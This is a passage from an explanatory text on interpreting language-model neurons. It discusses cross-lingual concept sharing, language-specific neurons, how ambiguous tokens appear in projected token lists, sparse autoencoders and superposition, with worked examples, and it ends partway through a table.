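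By the end of training, two languages shared on average roughly 83 of their top 500 neurons for a concept. Two random sets of 500 from the model's approximately 98,000 MLP neurons would share two or three. The overlap was greatest in layers 10 to 17. The first layers also contained many concept neurons, but few matched across languages, as expected if these neurons respond to particular spellings. A separate test gave results consistent with the greater overlap in the middle layers. Early in training, a simple classifier could tell from any layer which language the model was reading, but by the end it did worse in the middle layers than in the last ones.

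Shared spelling can't explain all of the overlap, because Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, four related languages that each have their own script, were also closely aligned. Script still mattered, since languages written in the Latin alphabet tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the rest. One weakness of the design is that every language received translations of the same sentences. If the English sentences about earthquakes often mention Japan, a neuron for Japan would score well for earthquakes in every language.

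The researchers also set the top 500 neurons for a concept to their typical values on sentences about it and let the model write from an empty prompt. With neurons selected on Spanish sentences, the model mostly wrote Spanish at step 10,000 of training, but mostly English at step 400,000, such as "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday". This suggests that by then the neurons probably represented the concept rather than Spanish words, though some of the other examples are only loosely on topic. Neurons selected on Swahili sentences never produced a notable amount of Swahili, which suggests that the model expresses shared concepts in the languages most common in its training data. These results come from 500 neurons acting together, and any one of them could have a more mixed role.

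### Moving a concept between translation prompts

Dumas and colleagues tested whether concept and language can vary separately. They used activation patching, which copies a vector from the model's run on one text into its run on another. In their main example, they prompted Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian in the first prompt and "lemon" from French to Chinese in the second. They copied the residual stream vector at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts.

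| Layer of the copied vector | What the model then answers |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as without the copy |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

In layers 12 to 16, the copy changed the output language but not the concept. The vector at the last position in those layers already specified the language but not yet the word.

The model could still store "book in German" and "book in Dutch" separately, with a route from each to Chinese. To test that, the researchers averaged vectors for "book" from five prompts, in which the word was in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian, and replaced the vector for the French word for "lemon" with the average. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging should have mixed them into something the model couldn't use. But the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than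 when the vector came from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages didn't produce this increase.

One of the five averaged words was already Chinese, which may have helped. Another experiment avoids this problem because the model wrote English definitions from averaged vectors, none of which came from an English word. These were slightly closer to dictionary definitions than the ones it wrote from a single foreign word. Averaging also improved translation in the other models the researchers tried, including Llama 3 8B. The concepts were simple, mostly things one can draw. The researchers did not test words that have no equivalent in many languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

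Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes similar results in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They studied its features, which are units in a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers with only a few units active at a time. In all three languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active, and they activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the question used. This required six times the features' normal strength, so they may be only part of the mechanism. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku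 as in a smaller model.

### Where in the network to expect translations

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, measured how evenly features of this kind are active across languages. They trained models with 12 layers on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and gave each feature the score

$$H = -\sum_{l} p_l \log p_l$$

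Here p is the share of the feature's active text sequences that are in language l. The score is the entropy of these shares, scaled so that a feature active in only one language scores 0 and one equally active in all five scores 1. The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle layers and low again near the end. A model with only four layers lacked this pattern.

Llama-3.2-1B, the source of the lists for neurons 6 and 13, showed the same rise and fall. Those neurons are in the fourteenth of sixteen layers, where features are becoming specific to one language again. Translations should be more common among neurons in the middle of the network, but many of those neurons act through later layers, so their lists may show neither the concept nor its translations.

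### Does the model pass through English?

The idea that language models "think in English" comes largely from work by Wendler and colleagues. They multiplied the residual stream at each layer by the unembedding matrix, a method called the logit lens. A projected token list uses the same multiplication, but on a neuron's weights instead of the residual stream. When Llama-2 had to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers gave "flower", and only the last layers gave "花". In the largest version, which has 80 layers, no language stood out in the first 40. English dominated from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese dominated in the last ten.

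Llama-2's training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, so a preference for English is unsurprising. The researchers suggest that the middle layers work with concepts, and that English words have vectors closer to those concepts because the model was trained on so much English. This is like the neuron in the toy table that writes "dog" with a little English added. The researchers didn't conclude that the model translates into English words and then out of them. Most of the vector in the middle layers pointed in directions with little effect on any token's score, which leaves a lot of room for information that isn't about particular words.

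Results from models with other training data qualify the claim further. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, used the logit lens on Aya-23-8B, a model trained on a balanced mixture of languages. When it translated from English to Chinese, several languages were visible in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, though English was still the strongest. In Llama 3.1-8B, English dominated until the last layers, and in a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese, Chinese dominated most layers. Over 54 translation tasks, Aya-23 differed significantly from Llama 3.1 in how strongly it activated eight of the thirteen languages tested.

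A model can form a shared representation without English. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and its features showed the same rise and fall in evenness across layers. It is also not fully clear how much a model's apparent internal language depends on the method used to measure it. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares several ways of estimating that language. The estimates were fairly stable across subjects and sets of candidate languages, but their pattern across layers could differ substantially between models.

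The evidence best fits concepts that are shared across languages but linked more strongly to the language that dominated the training text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for "large" had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its translations. Such a concept would produce a list that begins with English words and has one or two translations further down, and "English" would be the wrong label for it. Even a list with only English words at the top doesn't show that the neuron is limited to English.

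### Neurons for a language or a script

A neuron can also promote foreign tokens because it represents the language itself. To find such neurons, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measure how often each neuron is active in each language and compute the entropy of those rates, which is low when the activity is concentrated in few languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, a neuron active on 30% of Spanish tokens and 1% of the tokens in each of four other languages would score about 0.33. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses this method, first discarding neurons that are only weakly active in every language and then selecting the 1% to 5% with the lowest scores. When Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons for one language in LLaMA-2, the model's predictions got worse mainly for text in that language.

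*CRANE* (2026) selects neurons by their contribution to the output. It finds that switching them off harms the target language most, but describes them as still taking part in computation for other languages. Related languages are especially likely to share neurons. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) cites a finding that around 25% of the neurons active on a Japanese task were also active on a Chinese one. A list full of Chinese characters might therefore come from a neuron for Chinese, for Chinese and Japanese, or for the characters the two writing systems share. English has the fewest language-specific neurons across the models in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025), which fits the view that English is the default and needs fewer neurons to select it.

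The usual entropy method counts a neuron as active only when its activation is positive, but gated neurons can also act by subtracting their output vector. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of activations, including negative ones. Removing the neurons it selected did up to 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language, without harming the others.

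Many language neurons may handle only part of a language. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studied individual neurons in a task about antonyms in several languages. One neuron in layer 31, whose description mentions Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes, had activations that perfectly separated the prompts that called for an Arabic answer from the rest. The paper suggests that such neurons may handle subcategories, such as words of one part of speech in one language. It found no neuron that controlled the output language by itself. "Arabic" may therefore be too broad a label for a neuron with a list of Arabic tokens.

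### Borrowed words and accidents

Some tokens belong to several languages at once. Wendler and colleagues give the example of "an", which is common in English, French and German. Borrowed words such as "hotel" are similar, because one token can serve many languages, and its presence in a list says nothing about whether the neuron is multilingual. Words with a common origin are only slightly better evidence. A neuron that responds to the letters "inform" could promote "information", "información" and "informazione" without representing what they mean. Wendler and colleagues dropped foreign words that began with the same token as their English translation, and someone judging a list can do the same. "Dog" and "perro" are much stronger evidence than "information" and "información". (Words that are spelled alike but differ in meaning, such as "det", are a separate problem.)

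Foreign tokens also turn up by chance. If a fifth of a vocabulary were non-English, five randomly drawn tokens would include at least one foreign token about two-thirds of the time. Chance translations are far rarer. Suppose twenty of Llama-3.2-1B's 128,256 tokens translate the top token on a list. The probability that four other tokens drawn at random would include one of them is about 1 in 1,600. One foreign token that translates its neighbours is therefore better evidence that the mix of languages isn't accidental than several foreign tokens that don't.

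Neuron 13 is hard to judge. The character 负 in its list could be a fragment of 负载 ("load", as on an electrical circuit or a server), which fits a list about connections. But 负 doesn't mean "connect", and its appearance could be an accident. Tokens such as 连 ("link") or 断 ("break off") further down the list would be evidence that the concept is shared with Chinese.

Finally, a neuron may respond to both a language and something unrelated. For example, one neuron responds to Korean text and academic citations. The foreign tokens in such a neuron's list are meaningful, but no single concept covers the whole list.

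### Telling a concept from a language

Three checks separate most of these cases.

| Check | Shared concept | Language or script | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the foreign tokens translate others on the list? | Yes | No, but they share a language or script | No |
| When does the neuron fire? | With the concept, in every language | With one language, on any topic | Not in line with the foreign tokens |
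| What does forcing it to a high value change? | The topic | The language | Neither in a consistent way |

Checking for translations means looking up several words per language, since "shop" could be "magasin", "boutique" or "commerce" in French. Dumas and colleagues used BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, to collect every word for a concept, and counted the first token of each. The same procedure would identify "nu" as a possible start of "nuage". Merging spelling variants and printing more of the list also helps, since English forms may otherwise crowd out words from other languages.

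To check when the neuron fires, an annotator needs texts with and without the concept in each language. For the dog neuron, these are sentences about dogs and sentences about other things, in both Spanish and English. A neuron for Spanish fires on all the Spanish sentences, while a neuron for dogs fires on the dog sentences in both languages. A neuron that fires only on Spanish sentences about dogs represents something narrower, perhaps the word "perro". Activating examples from an English corpus can't distinguish these cases. The neuron may fire on the token before the word or on the word's last piece, as with English words.

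Researchers can test a neuron's effect on the output by steering, which means forcing the neuron to a high value while the model writes. In the BLOOM experiment, this changed the topic. Harrasse and colleagues changed the language by switching off the late features for one language and adding those for another. The word in the new language became much more likely, though getting exactly the right word usually took further adjustments. Switching neurons off can also change the language. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), disabling the 1,000 neurons most involved in moving from shared concepts to the output language made some answers come out in a neighbouring language, such as Chinese instead of Japanese, but they still answered the question.

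An empty prompt is a poor choice for this check, because the model may default to English whatever the neuron represents. With a Spanish prompt, forcing a neuron for dogs should produce Spanish text about dogs, and forcing a neuron for German should produce German text on the original subject. But these experiments changed whole groups of neurons or features. If forcing a single neuron changes neither the topic nor the language, it may be too weak on its own, and researchers then have to base the label on the other two checks.

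## What if one token has several unrelated meanings?

A model's vocabulary has one entry per spelling, and the entry doesn't record a meaning. The token " bank" has a single column in the unembedding matrix, whether it means a lender or the side of a river. The token " die" covers the English verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article in "die Katze" ("the cat"). A projected token list can therefore show that a neuron promotes " die" but not which of these words the neuron is about.

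Capitals and leading spaces remove some of this ambiguity, since " Polish" and " polish" are different tokens. But many homographs also have the same capitals and spacing, especially across languages. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) lists 2,806 words with the same spelling and meaning in Dutch and English, and 511 with the same spelling but different meanings, such as "met", which is Dutch for "with". Some words fit both groups, such as "monster", which can mean "monster" or "sample" in Dutch.

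A word's tokens don't show whether a similar word in another language has the same meaning. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) compared English words with Spanish, German and French ones in five multilingual models. Cognates (similar words with the same meaning) and homographs (words with the same spelling but different meanings) both had about 18 times the token overlap of non-cognates.

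### A word's vector as a weighted sum of its senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what a single vector for several meanings looks like. They studied older word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Imagine that someone goes through the training text, replaces every "bank" with either "bank1" (money) or "bank2" (river), and trains a vector for each. The vector for the original word should then be close to

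$$v_{bank} \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{bank1} + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{bank2}$$

where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times the two senses occur.

The proof relies on a simplified model of text. Each point in the text has a topic, represented by a random vector c, and each word appears there with a probability proportional to exp(c · v), where v is the word's vector. The words in a short window share one topic and are otherwise independent, so grammar and word order have no effect. The proof also requires that the sum that turns these values into probabilities depend only on the length of c, not on its direction.

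Under these assumptions, a word's vector is a linear transformation of the average of the vectors around it, with the same transformation for every word. Suppose "bank" occurs 1,000 times, 800 times about money and 200 times about rivers. The average over all 1,000 occurrences is then 0.8 times the money average plus 0.2 times the river average. A linear transformation preserves such sums, so the vector for "bank" is also 0.8 times the money sense's vector plus 0.2 times the river sense's vector. If those sense vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector for "bank" is (0.8, 0.2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the money sense and 0.24 with the river sense.

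Arora and colleagues tested the formula by merging random pairs of words into artificial words, each with two "senses" whose vectors were already known. They then trained new vectors for the artificial words. With ten pairs, the learned vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted sums. The average was still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

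For real ambiguous words, they built a vector for each sense from dictionary definitions and example sentences. The best combination of a word's sense vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.76 with the word's actual vector, so it accounts for a little over half of that vector's squared length. This test is also looser, because it allows any weights, not only those based on frequency.

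Researchers can sometimes split the sum back into separate meanings. Arora and colleagues looked for about 2,000 directions that would let them approximate every word's vector by combining at most five. For "tie", the words nearest to the five directions included "trousers, blouse, waistcoat", "scoreline, goalless, equaliser" and "wires, cables, wiring". Another set, "operatic, soprano, mezzo", has nothing to do with ties. The researchers say the last one or two directions for a word are often mistakes.

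The update rule for the columns of a transformer's unembedding matrix has a similar result to word2vec's, because the column for "bank" accumulates contexts about both money and rivers. Each meaning's weight in the column won't exactly match its frequency, because an occurrence moves the column less when the model already predicted it with confidence.

Some later work assumes this picture instead of testing it. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) assumes that every token's column is a weighted sum of concept vectors, plus an offset. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes "Apple" as a fruit direction and a company direction combined in one token. Its accuracy in classifying the two uses was 69% with a shared token and 65.7% with separate ones, so splitting the token did not help.

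Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, cautions that the sense vectors don't have to be at right angles, and that the formula describes a word's fixed vector, not the vector a transformer computes for "bank" in a particular sentence.

### Two lists that both contain "bank"

The formula shows when an ambiguous token is a sign of a mixed neuron. If w is the neuron's output vector and s stands for each sense vector, the score of "bank" is

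$$w \cdot u_{bank} \approx 0.8\,(w \cdot s_{money}) + 0.2\,(w \cdot s_{river})$$

Suppose that the two sense vectors are at right angles, that the vector for "loan" is purely about money, and that the one for "shore" is purely about rivers. Four neurons then give these scores:

| What the neuron writes | "loan" | "bank" | "shore" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money (1.0) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Rivers (1.0) | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
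| Money (0.7) and rivers (0.7) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The vector for "bank" (0.8 money, 0.2 rivers) | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

The money neuron raises "bank" because most of that token's vector points towards money. Raising "bank" doesn't also raise "shore", because each token's score depends only on the neuron's vector and that token's own vector. A list such as "loan, credit, bank, mortgage" is therefore compatible with one concept, even though "bank" has two meanings. If "shore" and "river" also rank high, the neuron's vector must have a component that points towards rivers.

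The other tokens on the list are usually the best guide to a token's meaning. For example, "die" is the German article if it appears with "der", "das" and "und", but the English verb if it appears with "died" and "death". A dictionary is less useful because it may give the wrong meaning. Geva and colleagues name homonyms as one reason their annotators found it hard to interpret tokens without context. Neuron 14 in the Llama layer has only forms of "det" in its top five, so the other top tokens don't help to identify the meaning. Tokens such as "som" and "ikke" further down the list would suggest Danish or Norwegian.

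The river neuron barely raises "bank", because the river meaning makes up only a fifth of the token's vector. Dozens of unambiguous river words could outrank it. Ambiguous tokens should therefore appear mainly in lists about their more common meaning, and a list about rivers that lacks "bank" is no evidence against the label "rivers".

The neuron in the bottom row copies the vector for "bank", so it promotes companions of both senses even though it relates to a single word. (In a real model, the vector would also have a part specific to the word, which would put "bank" and its spelling variants first.) With an 80–20 split, the river words would probably be too far down the list to notice, but a more even split could bring both groups to the top.

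A list that combines money words with river words can come from a neuron that represents two concepts, which researchers usually explain by superposition, or from one that represents the word "bank". The second explanation is plausible only if a single spelling links the two groups, so it wouldn't explain a list that combines Python code with romance novels.

### How the context settles the sense

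Although every "bank" starts with the same vector, the layers use the surrounding text to separate the senses. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) made a two-dimensional plot of the vectors that BERT, an older transformer, computes for "die" in 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. The vectors formed separate clusters for three meanings of the word. In a larger test, the researchers assigned each occurrence of a word to the sense whose average vector was closest to its own. This method scored 71.1 out of 100, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense.

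How well a model separates senses depends on the word and the model's size. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) tested whether models could judge if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, with the possible senses listed. The larger of two Llama 3 models was right 97.8% of the time for "bank" but 72.9% for "club". The smaller one was right 71.7% of the time for "bank" and 64.6% for "club".

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed ambiguous words through three models layer by layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between a homonym's two vectors was 0.48 in the early layers, 0.55 in the middle layers and 0.48 in the late layers. For the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", the distance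 was between 0.11 and 0.22.

The model's next-token predictions for the two sentences still grew further apart up to the last layers. When the researchers copied a late-layer vector from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the model's top ten predictions matched those for the source sentence, compared with only about 30% for early-layer vectors. Similar vectors in late layers therefore don't mean that the model has lost the distinction.

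Some of the sentences weaken these results. All three models process text from left to right, so the vector at "bank" can't depend on later words. In "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank" and can't affect its vector. The vectors at "bank" must be identical in "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", so copying one over the other would change nothing. The distances therefore partly reflect differences in wording unrelated to the word's sense.

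The same problem affects activating examples. A neuron that fires on "bank" in both of those sentences may appear to respond to both senses only because the model has not yet reached the deciding word. To check whether a neuron separates senses, an annotator needs examples in which the context comes before the word, such as "The river burst its bank".

### Neurons that respond to a word in any sense

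In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether neurons follow the word or its meaning. They paired sentences in four ways, with the same or different words and the same or different meanings, for 407 nouns and verbs, and compared the MLP activations at those words. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made activations more similar than sharing a meaning. They express the difference as

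$$R_{lex} = \frac{M_{\text{word only}} - M_{\text{meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

Each M is the average similarity for pairs that share only the word, only the meaning, both or neither. A positive ratio means the word contributes more than the meaning. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, and in LLaMA-2-13B from 0.91 to about 0.26. Meaning contributes relatively more in later layers, but still less than the word. GPT-2 and LLaMA often process the word before the context that decides its sense, which may partly explain why the word still contributes more. BERT, which uses the words on both sides, had a lower minimum of 0.21.

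Next, the researchers identified neurons in GPT-2 that fire reliably on one word and less on others. About two-thirds of these neurons responded almost equally to both of the word's senses, and only 0.1% separated them strongly. In the four smallest models, fewer than 1% of all neurons in any layer separated senses strongly. Other neurons also carry information about the sense. A classifier that used randomly chosen neurons identified the sense 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% for strongly selective neurons and 41.9% for those that responded almost equally to both senses.

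Removing neurons had effects consistent with this division. For "bank", setting the neurons selective for the financial sense to their average activations made GPT-2 worse at predicting sentences about money, but not sentences about river banks. Doing the same to neurons not selective for either sense had little effect on either kind of sentence. The effects were small, as one would expect from removing about 140 neurons.

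Ait Hou and Hwa argue that a neuron that fires on both meanings of "bank" shouldn't count as evidence of superposition, because it may represent the spelling. How often this matters is less clear. When neurons that count as polysemantic under standard measures fired on pairs of ambiguous words, about 57% of those pairs involved a shared word rather than two different concepts. But most of these neurons remained polysemantic after a deliberately conservative correction for word neurons, which reclassified only 6.5% of them in GPT-2's layer 6 and an average of 10.4% across its layers.

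For a neuron like this, "the word *bank*" is a better label than either "finance" or "finance and rivers".

### One spelling in one language

Other neurons respond to a spelling only in a particular language. In experimental models designed to make neurons easier to interpret, researchers found three early neurons that fire on "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. None of them fires on the English verb. Many early neurons in these models respond to one token in one language.

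Model size affects how specific such neurons are. A smaller model had one neuron for tokens that also occur in English but are German in context, while a larger model instead had separate neurons for individual tokens, such as "die" in German. An annotator who saw only the marked tokens might label the "die" neuron "death", but the surrounding text would show that the word is German.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives a more recent example. The automatic description of one neuron in layer 25 is the word "più" ("more") in an Italian context. Another neuron in that layer responds to both "più" and its Spanish translation "más", so one layer can contain both a language-specific neuron and a shared one. However, "più" isn't an English word, so these neurons don't show how the model treats homographs.

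A neuron for a whole language also helps identify the meaning of "die". *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) describes a neuron that strongly raises the scores of frequent German tokens and has almost no direct effect on frequent English ones. "Die" is among the most common words in German, so the neuron probably raises its score too. The English verb shares this token, so its score would also rise, but this does little harm if the neuron fires only on German text.

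Shared spellings don't seem to be a serious problem for multilingual models overall. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained bilingual models, varying how many tokens the two languages shared and how similar the tokens' meanings were. Any kind of overlap helped the models represent how meanings relate across languages. Models with shared tokens also did better on tests of inference and question answering than models with separate vocabularies.

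### Can sparse autoencoders separate senses?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. They want each feature to represent one concept, so ambiguous words are a natural test.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning, and in the other half it has different ones. For each sentence, they recorded which feature was most active at the word. A good SAE should give the same top feature for the same meaning and different top features for different meanings. They obtained these results for three publicly available SAEs:

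| Model the SAE was trained on | Same meaning, same top feature | Different meanings, different top features | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 38% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 32% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 30% | 52% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so only the GPT-2 SAE clearly did better than chance. Even that SAE had the same top feature in 62% of the pairs with different meanings. The figures for different meanings aren't enough on their own to judge an SAE, because one with random features would almost always have two different top features for a pair and score close to 100%.

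Minegishi and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2's fourth layer and found that accuracy rose from 60% to 67% as the number of features grew from 8 to 64 times the size of the model's vectors. Doubling the number of features again brought no gain. Features separated different meanings more often from about the sixth layer onwards. They also did so more often in the attention output than in the MLP output, which makes sense because attention brings in the context.

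Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary gives a token list, as it does for a neuron. When "space" appears in a sentence about astronauts, the top feature's list begins "flight, plane, shuttle, gravity". When it refers to the space between someone's teeth, the top feature's list begins "Layout, occupied, spaces, vacated", but also includes "shuttle".

The lists for "ball" are less convincing. When "ball" means a dance, the top tokens are "oons, istics, oon, antine, park". Minegishi and colleagues take "park" as a sign of the social event, but it fits "ballpark" much better, just as the other tokens fit "balloons", "ballistics", "balloon" and "Ballantine". This feature seems to complete words that begin with "ball", so the two sentences can have different top features even if the SAE hasn't separated the two meanings.

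The test may also be too strict in places, since many of its words have related senses. A feature that covers both outer space and a gap between teeth could represent the general idea of space. That explanation doesn't work for a feature that covers both a dance and a billiard ball, because those senses of "ball" are unrelated. And the test considers only the most active feature, so it misses cases where a less active one separates the senses.

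Ait Hou and Hwa found that between 18% and 36% of the features regularly active on an ambiguous word responded about equally to both senses, depending on the model and layer. An SAE with four times as many features did no better. But a feature can respond equally to both senses without representing the word. Their main example, feature 5132 in a GPT-2 SAE, responds alike to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", but it fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't be a detector for any one spelling. A feature for nouns would also respond equally to both senses of "bank", and "noun" would be a good label for it.

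## How does one neuron come to carry unrelated concepts?

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described a neuron in a small one-layer language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. A shared spelling can put money words and river words on one neuron's list, but it can't explain this combination.

The idea that one neuron can carry unrelated concepts is older than language models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it to a 1981 work by Hinton and cites examples from image-recognition networks in 2016 and 2017. The usual explanation today is superposition, which Barez and colleagues list among the field's core hypotheses. But chance and noise during training can also give a neuron several concepts.

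### Two concepts in one number

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case of superposition. A network has to store two concepts, each present (1) or absent (0), in a single number h. It can add 1 for the first concept and subtract 1 for the second, so a positive h means the first concept is present and a negative h means the second is.

| Concepts present | h | Concepts read back |
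|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Neither |
| Only the first | 1 | The first |
| Only the second | −1 | The second |
| Both | 0 | Neither |

The scheme fails only when both concepts are present. If each occurs independently with probability p, this happens with probability p². The network then gets both concepts wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p². A network that stores only the first concept and always treats the second as absent has an expected squared error of p. If each concept occurs in 5% of texts, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it. Sharing the number is better whenever p is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as the concepts get rarer.

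Reading the concepts back requires a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear readout can explain at most half of the variation in each concept, however rare the concepts are.

### What the toy model learned

*Toy Models of Superposition* tests whether training finds such arrangements by itself. The researchers generated artificial concepts, each with a value that is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. S is the sparsity. A small network compresses the n values in x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore them:

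$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one concept, and b is a set of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared error, with each concept weighted by an importance I:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Suppose that only concept i is present. The network's output for some other concept j should be zero, but it is

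$$x'_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W_j \cdot W_i)\,x_i + b_j\big)$$

The dot product of the two directions is the interference between the concepts. It is zero if they are at right angles. If it is negative, ReLU removes it without weakening concept j. If it is positive but small, a slightly negative offset can cancel it, but this also weakens concept j when it is present. Interference is harder to remove when several concepts are present at once, because their contributions can add up. Sparse concepts are seldom present together, so the network can gain more from storing extra concepts than it loses to interference.

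In one experiment, the network had five concepts of different importance and only two dimensions. When the concepts were almost always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a concept at full strength adds about 0.31 to each of its neighbours, which the offsets have to suppress. The same network without ReLU never benefits from storing more concepts than it has dimensions.

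The number of directions that fit at nearly right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Llama-3.2-1B's unembedding matrix has 128,256 token vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. By a formula that Shi and colleagues give, even the best arrangement of that many equal-length vectors would leave at least one pair with a very small overlap, a cosine of about 0.022.

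### Why each neuron ends up with several concepts

An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of its neurons separately. The network above doesn't do this to its hidden numbers, so they aren't neurons in the usual sense. The researchers also trained networks with true neurons.

When a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons have to represent more than one concept. Spreading each concept over several neurons increases the overlap. If d concepts are each spread over k of a layer's m neurons, each neuron helps represent dk/m concepts on average. Shi and colleagues describe a trained toy network with 50 neurons in which each concept uses five to seven neurons and each neuron helps represent ten to twelve concepts. If a layer with 8,192 neurons stored 50,000 concepts on five neurons each, the average neuron would help represent about 30.

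The concepts are still distinguishable because each one has its own combination of neurons. Suppose five neurons represent a concept, and each also fires on 10% of texts without that concept because it helps represent others. If those extra firings are independent, all five fire together on only one in 100,000 of those texts.

The same arrangement works on the output side. Each of the five output vectors contains the shared concept's direction along with the directions of that neuron's other concepts. When all five neurons fire, the sum of their outputs includes the shared direction five times and most of the other directions only once. The sum therefore points largely towards the shared concept, even though no single output vector does. A projected token list is computed from only one of these vectors, so it also reflects the directions that the other neurons would normally outweigh.

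The concepts on a neuron can have different weights. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a model with 40 neurons trained to compute the absolute values of 100 concepts. Many of these neurons had one primary concept with a large weight and one or more secondary concepts with smaller weights. The primary concept produces nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations, and the secondary concepts produce weaker ones. A list of the top 32 activating examples could therefore make the neuron seem to have only one concept.

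Concepts don't share directions at random either. In the toy networks, concepts that tended to occur together were stored at right angles where possible, while concepts that never occurred together were more likely to interfere. Bricken and colleagues' neuron fits this pattern, since Korean text rarely contains an HTTP request and a model therefore loses little by using one neuron for both. This may be why the concepts on a polysemantic neuron often seem so unrelated.

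### How two concepts interleave in a token list

Suppose a neuron's output vector is a weighted sum of two concept directions:

$$w = a\,c_1 + b\,c_2$$

If u is a token's column in the unembedding matrix, the token's score is the weighted sum of its match with each concept:

$$z_t = w \cdot u_t = a\,(c_1 \cdot u_t) + b\,(c_2 \cdot u_t)$$

Take a neuron that promotes words about boats and words about anger. Ten boat words match the first concept: "boat" (0.60), "ship" (0.56), "sail" (0.52), "harbour" (0.48), "deck" (0.44), "anchor" (0.40), "crew" (0.39), "dock" (0.38), "mast" (0.37) and "port" (0.36). Five anger words match the second: "angry" (0.58), "fury" (0.54), "rage" (0.50), "furious" (0.46) and "outrage" (0.42). Each word has a match of zero with the other concept. Keeping a at 0.7 and lowering b gives these lists:

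| Rank | b = 0.7 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | boat 0.420 | boat 0.420 | boat 0.420 |
| 2 | **angry** 0.406 | ship 0.392 | ship 0.392 |
| 3 | ship 0.392 | sail 0.364 | sail 0.364 |
| 4 | **fury** 0.378 | harbour 0.336 | harbour 0.336 |
| 5 | sail 0.364 | deck 0.308 | deck 0.308 |
| 6 | **rage** 0.350 | **angry** 0.290 | anchor 0.280 |
| 7 | harbour 0.336 | anchor 0.280 | crew 0.273 |
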